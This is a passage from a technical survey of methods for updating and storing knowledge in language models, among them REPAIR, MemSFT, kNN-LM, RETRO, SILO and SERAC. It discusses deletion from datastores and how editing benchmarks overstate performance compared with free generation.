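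### REPAIR: replacing the worst shard

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends WISE by testing the stored edits after each round of editing and calculating each shard's error rate. If an error rate is too high, or too many failed edits have accumulated, it deletes the shard with the highest rate and trains a new one on the failed edits. It also groups similar edits for training and, when merging shards, gives more weight to those with a lower training loss.

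After 1,000 zsRE edits, the reported scores were:

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, WISE | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, REPAIR | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REPAIR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Fang and colleagues measured a locality of 0.99 for WISE on the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, while the REPAIR comparison gives 0.51 for WISE on a model listed as LLaMA-3-8B. In the REPAIR results, another baseline, MEMIT-MASS, also has the same scores on LLaMA-3-8B as on Qwen2.5-7B at 1, 30 and 120 edits, which suggests a copying error.

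On Qwen2.5, REPAIR's grouping of similar edits raised locality from 29% to 43% but cut the share of successful edits from 44% to 23%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after 100 edits. The original weights were frozen, so some MMLU questions must have gone to the edited copy. The paper estimates that REPAIR makes 0.8 to 0.9 edits a minute and WISE about 1.8, but it also reports that either method takes about 412 seconds for 100 edits, which is more than 14 a minute.

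Replacing shards also makes it harder to keep a list of edits. A failed edit can move to a new shard and later be merged with others again, so the operator would have to record every deletion, retraining and merge. The published steps retrain only on failed edits, so edits that worked in the deleted shard are lost unless the system also stores them. Wang, Wang and colleagues promise edit logs and reversible edits with the released code, and they recommend that operators review edits and control who can make them.

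### MemSFT: a second model as the memory

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, published in July 2026, store new knowledge in a complete second language model with 8 billion weights. It runs beside a frozen main model and is meant for whole fields, such as biology or law, and not for single corrections. Both models predict the next token, and the system combines the predictions:

p = (1 − λ)·p_main + λ·p_memory

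A small network, the router, sets λ between 0 and 1 for each token. It uses the hidden states of both models and measures of how confident each prediction is.

MemSFT first builds a datastore that links the hidden state at each point in a training answer to the token that came next. It then trains the memory to reproduce both the correct answers and the predictions that a search of this datastore would give. The system doesn't need the datastore after training.

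The main test used 500,000 training examples about DNA, RNA and proteins. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on 21 biology tasks and five general benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction following.

| Method | Biology average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | 83.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| LoRA | 32.1 | 73.6 |
| MemSFT | 42.9 | 83.6 |

The router accounts for much of this. With λ fixed at 0.7 for every token, the biology score was 29.7 and the general score fell to 44.3. In one answer about seismic waves, the router gave the memory an average weight of 0.20 for function words and 0.99 for numbers in the predicted profile. Biological sequences and columns of numbers look different from ordinary text, which probably makes them easier to route. But the method also worked on legal questions, where it matched LoRA's score (56.5) without LoRA's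 loss of general ability. Wang, Shi and colleagues did not test whether the method can correct a single fact.

One memory can serve several main models if they use the same vocabulary. The same biology memory raised the score of a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 1.1 to 42.1. By the paper's estimate, adapting four Qwen3 models this way took less than a quarter of the computation of fine-tuning each one. The saving applies only to training. In use, the memory runs for every token, so pairing it with a main model of the same size roughly doubles the computation.

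An operator can remove everything MemSFT has added by disconnecting the memory and the router, which leaves the original model intact. The smallest unit that can be removed is a whole field, which had up to 500,000 examples in these tests. While the memory is connected, the system mixes its predictions into the output at every token, so MemSFT can't guarantee unchanged output for any text, as WISE does below its threshold. Each entry in the training datastore came from a known example, but the trained memory blends the entries and keeps no link back to any of them.

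## Keeping knowledge in a searchable datastore instead of in weights

MemSFT uses its datastore only during training. A system can instead keep the datastore and search it whenever it answers. Each entry comes from a known passage, so an operator can add or delete text without training anything.

### kNN-LM: looking up the next word

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM) by adding a datastore to a trained language model without changing its weights. To fill the datastore, they ran the model once over a collection of text and saved one entry per token. Each entry's key is the vector of 1,024 numbers that enters the model's last feed-forward layer and represents the text so far. The entry's value is the token that came next.

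To predict the next word of a text x, the system takes four steps:

1. It computes the vector f(x) for the text at the same layer.
2. It finds the k entries whose keys lie closest to f(x). Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. It applies a softmax to the negative distances, so that closer entries get larger weights, and adds up the weights of entries with the same next word. The result is a probability for each word, p_kNN.
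4. It mixes this with the model's own prediction, p_LM, using a fixed number λ between 0 and 1:

p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Suppose that after "The chancellor of Germany is" an outdated model gives Scholz a probability of 0.70 and Merz 0.10. Let k = 3, and let each surname be one token.

| Stored text | Next word | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's chancellor is | Merz | 1 | 0.67 |
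| The head of the German government is | Merz | 2 | 0.24 |
| In 2023 the chancellor of Germany was | Scholz | 3 | 0.09 |

The neighbors' weights are e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, each divided by their sum, so p_kNN is 0.91 for Merz and 0.09 for Scholz. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives Merz 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30 and Scholz 0.55, so the model keeps its old answer even though the datastore holds the correct one. With λ = 0.65, Merz gets 0.63 and Scholz 0.30, and the answer changes to Merz. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text and 0.65 when it held a new kind of text.

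The formula also shows how much each entry contributed. With λ = 0.65, the first entry accounts for 0.43 of Merz's probability of 0.63, the second for 0.16 and the model for 0.04. An operator can see which slots a memory layer read, but cannot divide up the final probability in this way because later layers transform the slots' values.

On WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, a datastore built from the model's own training text lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining the outputs of two of the model's own layers recovers 55% of this gain without any search, so the stored facts were not responsible for all of it.

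A second experiment is better evidence that a datastore can replace training. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a datastore of about 3 billion Wikipedia tokens lowered its perplexity to 13.73, while a model of the same design trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. That design had 247 million weights, so a larger model might have learned more from the text. The datastore was a poorer substitute for training when the subject changed. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which a datastore of books lowered to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

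### RETRO and retrieval-augmented generation

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* that storing a vector for each of Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens takes 15 terabytes. Their own model, RETRO, stores passages instead and needs 215 gigabytes for the same text. A kNN-LM can narrow this gap by using shortened vectors, with a small loss of accuracy.

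RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. Each database entry holds one chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, and its key is a vector that a separate, frozen BERT model computes from the chunk. After each chunk of the current text, RETRO searches for similar chunks, and a small network encodes the results. The main model uses these encodings through extra attention layers as it writes the next chunk. This lets it interpret the retrieved passages, whereas kNN-LM only uses retrieved entries to adjust the probabilities of the next word.

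Borgeaud and colleagues built language models that retrieve text from a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. On NaturalQuestions, their 7.5-billion-weight model answered 45.5% of questions correctly with retrieved Wikipedia passages, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without them. They could add retrieval to an already trained model by training only the new parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model. With retrieval switched off, that model behaved exactly as it had before.

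With the full database, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 22.96 to 3.92, partly because the model copied text from the database that overlapped with the test articles.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems now usually search a collection for passages relevant to the user's question, place the best ones in the prompt and let the model answer. This is simpler than the 2020 model by Patrick Lewis and colleagues that gave the method its name. It works with any model that accepts text, even one whose weights the operator cannot see. The operator can log which passages were in the prompt but, as with slots, has to remove a passage to learn whether it affected the answer.

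### SILO: putting riskier text where it can be removed

In kNN-LM's first experiment and in RETRO, the searchable text overlapped with the training text, so deleting an entry did not remove what the weights had learned from it. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) kept the searchable and training text separate in *SILO Language Models*. They trained models of 1.3 billion weights only on text with little legal risk, and put copyrighted or private text in a datastore that the models consult when they answer.

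The training collection contains 228 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. The main model was trained on a stricter selection of about 100 billion tokens, of which 59% was program code and 27% legal text. It predicted similar material well but did poorly on news, novels and emails. Min and colleagues compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. The table gives perplexity on some of the eight kinds of text in their main test, and the average over all eight.

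| Test text | SILO, no datastore | One retrieved block in the prompt | kNN-LM datastore | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The kNN-LM datastore closed 91% of the average gap to Pythia. The test favoured kNN-LM because each kind of text had its own datastore of matching material and its own value of λ, whereas a deployed system would have to find the right material in one mixed collection. Pythia also improves when given a datastore, so the comparison is uneven.

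To measure the effect of removing books from the datastore, Min and colleagues tested the model on each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn, always leaving that novel out of the datastore. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six novels in the datastore and 16.5 with all seven removed, close to the model's 17.4 without any datastore. Removal needed no retraining and took away most of the improvement. The remaining 0.9 points came from other books in the datastore.

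Searching a datastore slows text generation. On one GPU, a model generated 1,829 tokens a second on Wikipedia without retrieval. Retrieving a block of text from a 1.2-billion-token datastore and adding it to the prompt cut this to 420, and a kNN-LM search over a billion entries cut it to 27. Searching fewer parts of the index raised kNN-LM's speed to 71 tokens a second but worsened perplexity from 14.2 to 14.6. The test machine read its disk slowly, so faster storage would reduce the slowdown.

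### SERAC: edits as text records

A datastore can also hold individual corrections. SERAC, the editor introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), stores each edit as text, such as a question and its new answer, and adds two small networks to an unchanged model. The first, a scope classifier, estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a new input. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second network, a counterfactual model, answers using that edit and the input. Otherwise the original model answers.

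A model that reads an edit as text can better answer questions that follow from it. After the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the right answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is the UK, not the stored answer, "Boris Johnson". Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with an editor that returns the stored answer whenever the input's hidden state is close to the edit's, much like a codebook. They also tested a version that used SERAC's classifier but placed the edit in the original model's prompt. The scores below are the share of inputs within an edit's scope that each system answered correctly after ten edits.

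| Test | Stored answer returned | Edit placed in the prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 0.944 | 0.487 | 0.986 |
| Rewordings and logical consequences | 0.515 | 0.278 | 0.913 |
| Checking claims against new evidence | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.877 |

The middle column is a weak test of current RAG because the question-answering model had 770 million weights and had not been trained to use such prompts. Current models follow text in their prompts much better.

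Most of SERAC's errors came from misjudging whether an edit applied. On the harder questions within an edit's scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. On claims that resembled an edit but fell outside its scope, the classifier was right 70.6% of the time. Codebooks also have difficulty determining whether an edit applies.

Each SERAC record takes about 3 kilobytes, and adding edits one by one gives exactly the same system as adding them together. Deleting a record therefore leaves the system as it would have been without that edit, as long as SERAC's two networks stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues also reused a trained editor on several sizes of the same model with almost no change in the editor's scores.

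They used at most 75 edits in these tests, and they note that the collection could grow without limit. To address this, they suggest training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the collection. That would cap its size, but it would put the edits back into shared weights, where an operator could no longer delete them individually.

### What deletion reaches

An operator can search a datastore for a name, a document or a phrase and list every entry that contains it. A memory slot holds only numbers, so an operator cannot search it this way without a separate record of what each slot stores. Once the operator deletes an entry from the datastore, it can no longer contribute to any prediction, and no test of the model is needed to confirm this.

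Deleting one entry may not remove a fact, because other entries may also contain it. If the operator deletes the first entry in the kNN-LM example, the search returns the next closest one in its place. Suppose that new entry names Merkel and lies at distance 4. The second entry now has most of the weight, and with λ = 0.65 the system gives Merz a probability of 0.47 and Scholz 0.40. The answer changes back only after the operator deletes both Merz entries. A search for "Merz" finds both here, but it would miss a passage that calls him only "the new chancellor". In the Harry Potter experiment, any quotations from the novels in other stored books would have remained.

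The system may also hold material derived from the deleted text:

- Vectors computed from the text need deleting along with it. In kNN-LM, one document has as many vectors as tokens.
- The search index groups keys around centres learned from a sample of them. If the deleted entry was in the sample, it still has a slight influence on where later searches look.
- Saved search results and answers can outlive the entry. Borgeaud and colleagues computed the neighbours of all their training text in advance and stored them with it.
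- Summaries of a passage are separate texts, and so are records that an assistant wrote after reading it. An operator can find them only if the system kept their sources.
- A model trained on retrieved passages, or trained to imitate a system that used them, keeps what it learned.

The largest gap is that the base model also learns from its training text. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens of its training data while it learned, so emptying the database would not remove that text's effect on the weights. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest keeping private material only in the database and training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights. SILO keeps such material out of training from the start, but its guarantee covers only text that never entered the training collection. Min and colleagues did not filter personal information out of that collection,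 which matters where the law requires deletion.

### Facts, skills and the choice between them

Lin and colleagues accept retrieval as the natural choice for facts, but they also want models to improve with experience, as a coding assistant might. They doubt that retrieval suits such tasks, because it is hard to know which past episode to search for. A description of an earlier bug may share no words with a description of the current one, even though the same habit of checking would prevent both.

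Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* that kNN-LMs do well when patterns in the input are enough to determine the answer, but struggle when the model must combine several pieces of information. The models still failed to find the right answers with perfect retrieval, so better search would not have solved the problem. SILO's results were similar. Its datastore raised average accuracy on ten classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, with large gains in judging whether reviews were positive, but accuracy in deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell slightly, from 56.0% to 55.2%.

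These results are stronger evidence against kNN-LM than against RAG, because RAG gives the model whole passages to reason about. They also do not show that models can learn skills through slots, since Lin and colleagues tested only facts and Wu's memory table learned word inflection less well than LoRA.

For facts, the direct evidence favours retrieval and continued fine-tuning over specialized editors. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The five models they examined could not answer about 82% of the questions beforehand. They found that retrieval, and continued fine-tuning combined with averaging of model weights, can both do better than the editors, even on the editors' own measures.

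At SERAC's 3 kilobytes per record, all half a million facts in WikiBigEdit would take about 1.5 gigabytes. Choosing the right record is a bigger obstacle than storage, and some questions need two records. For example, WikiBigEdit includes the facts "podcast is named after iPod" and "iPod is made by Apple". A question that asks which company made the device behind the word "podcast" doesn't mention the iPod, so one search may find the first fact and miss the second. Searching again with the first result can help, but adds delay.

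The newer work on memory layers leaves open how they compare with retrieval. Lin and colleagues ran no RAG baseline, and Goyal and colleagues compared their sparse updates with full fine-tuning. Their results show that training slots works better than training all the weights, but not that it works better than retrieval.

*MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores facts in the weights of a separate BERT encoder instead of in a datastore or the language model itself. The encoder turns each question into a vector, and a small trained network converts the vector into a form that a frozen language model can read as part of its prompt. When the language model changes, the operator keeps the encoder and retrains only the small network. After 10,000 edits from CounterFact on LLaMA3, reliability was 93.9%, generalization 83.4% and locality 92.1%. On zsRE, the average of the three scores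 stayed nearly constant up to 60,000 edits.

Li and colleagues compared MindBridge with seven editors but not with retrieval. Their scores for GRACE on LLaMA3 are identical on both datasets, which suggests a copying error. MindBridge shares a drawback with side memories, in that an operator can detach the whole encoder but cannot delete a single fact from it. A datastore of the same facts would allow that deletion but would require a search for every question.

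## Testing whether an update works in ordinary use

After changing some slots, an operator needs to know whether users will get the new answer. Published scores are a poor guide because, in most editing papers, the model gets help during the test that it would not have in use.

### Six checks for any update

Suppose an operator has updated a model to name Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany in place of Olaf Scholz. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong:

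1. **The exact question.** Ask it in the format the deployed system uses, including any standing instructions, as well as in the bare form used for the edit.
2. **Rewordings.** Use phrasings that played no part in the update, such as "Who heads the German government?"
3. **Free generation.** Let the model write until it stops by itself, and grade everything it wrote.
4. **Dependent facts.** Ask something whose answer follows from the change. "Which party does the German chancellor belong to?" should now give the CDU instead of the SPD.
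5. **Earlier edits.** Repeat the first four checks for updates made before this one. *HiEdit* (2026) scores the earliest edits separately for this purpose, averaging their results on the edited questions and on rewordings.
6. **Unrelated abilities.** Ask about neighbouring facts, such as Germany's president, and run general tests of reading, mathematics and following instructions.

The operator should also run the checks on the model as it was before the update, because it may already pass some of them.

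Grading answers by exact match marks correct synonyms as wrong, so many researchers have a second language model judge them. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased when the target is under five tokens long and the answer is much longer. Their grades are also based only on the text, so they don't show whether the old fact is still stored in the updated model. Reading a sample of the answers by hand is a sensible precaution.

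### Teacher forcing

The usual help is teacher forcing, a technique from training. The test program gives the model the question together with the correct answer and asks it to predict each token of that answer from the correct tokens before it. In free generation, the model has only its own earlier tokens to go on. With x for the question, y* for the correct answer and ŷ for the model's output, the two rules for token j are

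teacher forcing: ŷ_j = the most probable token after x, y*₁ … y*_(j−1)

free generation: ŷ_j = the most probable token after x, ŷ₁ … ŷ_(j−1)

Suppose an edit meant to change the model's answer from "Olaf Scholz" to "Friedrich Merz" fails. In free generation, the model still answers "Olaf Scholz". Under teacher forcing, the program replaces "Olaf" with "Friedrich" before the model predicts the next token. The model may well predict "Merz", since it has read about Friedrich Merz before. It then scores 0.5 for getting one of two tokens right, even though it would not generate "Friedrich Merz" on its own.

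Unedited models can score well above zero under teacher forcing. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested an unedited Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on the new answers they were about to teach it, and it scored 0.331 on zsRE.

### The Mirage study

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help matters. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each item has a question and answer, a rewording written by GPT-4 and an unrelated question. In one item, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola), the rewording is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and the unrelated question is about a London clock tower. They edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly, which left 12,715 for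 Llama-2-7b-chat, and made each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

They then scored the same edits in two ways.

| | Usual editing test | Ordinary-use test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of answer | Cut at the length of the correct answer | A full stop, a line break or the model's own end marker |
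| Score | Share of matching tokens | Right or wrong, as judged by GPT-4o-mini |

The results for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit were:

| Editor | Edited question, usual | Edited question, ordinary use | Rewording, usual | Rewording, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning on the answer's tokens) | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.966 | 0.560 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.744 | 0.411 |
| MEMIT (ROME extended to several layers) | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.791 | 0.450 |
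| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.087 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.877 | 0.122 |

The two editors that store their edits separately from the original weights did worst. Averaged over all editors and three models, the score on edited questions fell from 0.956 to 0.389 on QAEdit and from 0.956 to 0.438 on zsRE, so the new benchmark was not the main cause of the drop.

GRACE did better on reworded questions than on the edited questions themselves, probably because QAEdit included only questions the model had failed. The unedited model could still answer some of the reworded versions correctly. Both scores are about what one would expect if GRACE almost never applied its entries.

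### Where the score goes

Yang and colleagues also changed the test conditions one at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Generate freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
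| Use a judge instead of token matching | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

GRACE fails when the prompt changes, because its key depends on the prompt's last token and the instruction format puts a different token there. It still scores 0.412 under teacher forcing, but mostly because the test supplies the correct preceding tokens. In free generation, its score falls to 0.036.

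WISE's score drops most at the last step because its answers often start correctly and then go wrong. Yang and colleagues found three ways this happens. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another answer correctly named Mary Kom but added an irrelevant remark about the Olympics. A third began with the correct "April 1st" and added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output at the length of the correct answer hides all three problems.

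Yang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in GRACE's and WISE's scores to run-ons. Their figures support this for WISE, but GRACE's score had already dropped to 0.003 before answers could run on. Run-ons did hurt GRACE when the prompt was the bare question, where letting answers finish naturally cut its score from 0.992 to 0.301.

Run-ons probably occur in part because an edit trains the model to produce the answer but does little to teach it to stop there. The prompt matters too. With natural stopping, FT-M scored 0.202 on bare questions and 0.528 with the instruction, which makes it clearer that a short answer is wanted. The grading was also strict, since the judge's instructions count a correct answer repeated several times as wrong, though some users who would reject a false date would tolerate the repetition.

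### After 1,000 edits

In deployment, corrections arrive one after another. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence and tested the final model. These are the scores for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Editor | Reliability, usual | Reliability, ordinary use | Locality, usual | Locality, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.973 | 0.531 | 0.420 | 0.072 |
| ROME | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
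| MEMIT | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.370 | 0.015 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.802 | 0.195 | 0.676 | 0.184 |

Fine-tuning kept the most edits but destroyed nearly everything else. The paper's text reports an average reliability of 9.3% for the other editors across three models, but its table shows that this average includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

WISE had perfect locality in its original tests and again when Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat with zsRE edits. Its locality fell to 0.184 on QAEdit, possibly because the unrelated questions used to measure locality resemble NaturalQuestions, one of QAEdit's sources, which makes them harder for WISE to tell from edits.

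The gap between two published GRACE results is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.93 after 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, while Yang and colleagues got 0.317 on zsRE with the chat version of that model, although both groups used the usual kind of test. Repeating the test with one's own model and settings is safer than relying on a published GRACE score.

In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, and after each batch they retested all the edits made so far. Scores for the first batch started high but fell sharply as later batches were added.

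### Locality means little without generalization

GRACE scores a perfect 1.000 on locality, but this does not show that its edits work. A model that has never been edited also scores 1.000, and an edit that never applies cannot lower the score.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) includes the unedited model in its comparison. After 1,000 zsRE edits to a Llama 3 model, GRACE scored 0.2851 on edited questions, 0.2705 on rewordings and 1.0000 on locality, almost the same as the unedited model's 0.2845, 0.2700 and 1.0000.

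An operator should therefore interpret locality alongside the score on rewordings and the unedited model's scores. With a codebook, the operator can also check more directly by logging how often an entry applies to rewordings. If entries almost never apply, high locality is not evidence that the edits are precise.

Researchers use "locality" for two different measures. Some report the share of answers that an update leaves unchanged, as WISE's formula does, and others report the share that are correct. An unedited model can score far below 1 on the second measure, so a score of 0.5 may mean that the update changed none of the answers.

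### Newer editors under free generation

The clearest recent comparison under free generation is in Jung, Son and Lim's paper, which introduces GLIME. This method fine-tunes five layers of the model on each new fact. To limit damage, GLIME retrains on a few earlier edits at each step, adds a loss that rewards good answers to unrelated requests, and removes from each gradient the directions that recent edits used. AlphaEdit, the strongest older method in the comparison, also changes the original weights, but only in directions that should have little effect on existing knowledge.

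The researchers applied, in sequence, 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark that includes questions about the consequences of each edit. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Editor | Edited question, teacher forcing | Edited question, free | Rewording, free | Unrelated question, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.714 |
| WISE | 0.479 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.121 |
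| AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.209 |
| GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.379 |

In free generation, GLIME beat AlphaEdit by 23 points on the edited questions and 29 on rewordings. The lead was smaller on zsRE after 743 edits, where GLIME scored 0.670 on edited questions and 0.598 on rewordings, and AlphaEdit scored 0.538 and 0.451. With Qwen2.5-7B on zsRE, the lead shrank to 6 points on edited questions and 10 on rewordings.

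The test was more lenient than the one in the Mirage study, because an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in its first 16 tokens. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, GLIME's score on edited questions fell only from 0.830 to 0.775.

GLIME's gains came with a loss of other knowledge. Under teacher forcing, GRACE scored the same as the unedited model on unrelated questions (0.571), so its 0.714 in free generation is probably close to the unedited model's score there too. Compared with 0.714, GLIME lost nearly half of the answers to unrelated questions. GLIME's broader abilities held up better. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the original model scored 0.532, GLIME 0.486 and WISE 0.209.

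Both leading methods write to shared weights, so an operator cannot list or withdraw individual edits. Jung, Lee and Lim's LightEdit allows this by storing each edit as text outside the model. For each question, it retrieves the five closest edits, and a classifier discards the irrelevant ones. If any remain, LightEdit adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. Otherwise, the original model answers without these changes.

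After 1,000 edits from RIPE, a benchmark built to test how a change affects related facts, the scores were:

| Method | Edited question | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.296 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| GRACE | 0.370 | 0.272 | 1.000 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.983 | 0.482 | 0.286 |
| LightEdit | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.998 |

LightEdit has the best scores of any method here, but its prompt asks for a one-token answer, so the test could not detect run-ons. Its scores are not directly comparable with GLIME's, which come from free generation.

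The ranking of editors changes again with longer sequences. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested editors on 2,000 to 15,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100, but did not include GRACE or WISE. Its method, RLEdit, trains a small network to turn each edit's gradient into a weight change, and it did best on most measures at every length. In a separate run of 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, RLEdit scored 89.4% on edited questions.

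Liu and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent test. They made 10,000 zsRE edits to the instruction-tuned version of that model, also in batches of 20, and measured 67.4% for RLEdit. When they made the edits one at a time, all its scores fell to zero. AlphaEdit collapsed in the same way on CounterFact, where their own editor, GEDIT, still got 64.7% of rewordings right. They required the model to rank the new answer first, which is stricter than the older practice of checking whether it had become more probable than the old one, but they did not test free generation. An operator who expects to make corrections one at a time should test them that way, because results from larger batches may not carry over.

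### Facts that depend on the changed one

Changing one fact often changes others. One edit in MQuAKE changes Frank R. Strayer's citizenship from the United States to Canada. The model must then answer a question about who heads the government of his country of citizenship, which requires combining the new fact with one it learned before the edit.

In the published sample, GLIME named Justin Trudeau, the benchmark's expected answer. WISE repeated "Canada", and GRACE's model replied that it could not verify the answer. The benchmark's answer is out of date because Trudeau left office in 2025, so tests of dependent facts need updating too.

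On the full set of such questions, GLIME scored 0.184, AlphaEdit 0.079, GRACE 0.060 and WISE 0.028. GLIME had answered 83% of the edited questions. The models also had trouble with multiple-choice questions that offered the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain". GLIME picked the new answer 63% of the time, AlphaEdit 43% and GRACE 1%. GRACE mostly picked the old answer.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes two ways an edited model can fail partway through answering such a question. In one example, the model stated the new fact and then drifted to an irrelevant subject. In another, it stated the new fact, took it back and answered from its original knowledge.

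Slots add their own difficulty, because a question about a consequence of an edit may not lead the model to the changed slots. Another MQuAKE edit changes the birthplace of jazz to Indonesia, and the dependent question asks where the genre played by the drummer Hamid Drake was created, without using the word "jazz". A codebook entry for the jazz question would probably not match, and if it did, it could only return its stored answer. In a table addressed by words, the model would not read the rows for "jazz" unless it wrote the word itself.

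Asking the model to reason in writing might help, since it could write "jazz" before answering and so reach the changed slots. *EtCon* (2025) tests edits with an instruction to reason step by step and judges the complete output. An operator should run dependent questions both with and without such an instruction.

### What the tests of sparse memory fine-tuning cover

The tests of sparse memory fine-tuning by Lin and colleagues already cover rewordings, earlier updates and unrelated facts.

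Their check on mathematics was weaker. They measured the model's loss on GSM8K, which is its error in predicting each token of a worked solution given the correct text before it. Because of this teacher forcing, a low loss does not guarantee that the model can solve the problems itself. The WikiText perplexity that Gupta and colleagues used to measure forgetting has the same limitation.

These two papers and the one by Goyal and colleagues report no results on dependent facts or QAEdit, and no comparisons with GRACE or WISE. It is therefore unknown whether a model updated this way would stop cleanly after giving a new answer or draw the right conclusions from it.

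Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on CounterFact, whose standard scores do not cover dependent facts, so tables addressed by words also still need to be tested on those facts.

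## Reading what a slot stores

Tests of an updated model show what it answers, but not what its slots contain. An operator may need to know a slot's contents, for instance before deleting one that nobody remembers changing. Some early neural networks stored whole, readable sentences, but a slot in a memory layer holds only a list of numbers. The operator has to work out what those numbers do from how the model uses them.

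### Memories that anyone could read

*Memory Networks* (Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes, 2014) describes a system that answered questions about short stories and stored one sentence per slot. Given a question, the system picked the slot that matched it best, then scored the slots again against the question and that first sentence together to pick a second. In one story, Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the system should select "Joe left the milk" and then "Joe travelled to the office". Someone checking the system can read the two selected sentences and judge whether the answer follows from them. If the answer is "bathroom", they can tell from those sentences whether the search or the final step went wrong.

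Training this system required labels showing which sentences supported each answer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) removed that requirement. Its model gives every sentence a weight and reads the weighted average, in up to three passes. With 1,000 training questions for each of 20 kinds of story question, its average error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for the version with labels. We can see the weight on each sentence at each pass, but because the answer comes from a mixture of sentences, a high weight suggests that a sentence decided the answer without proving it.

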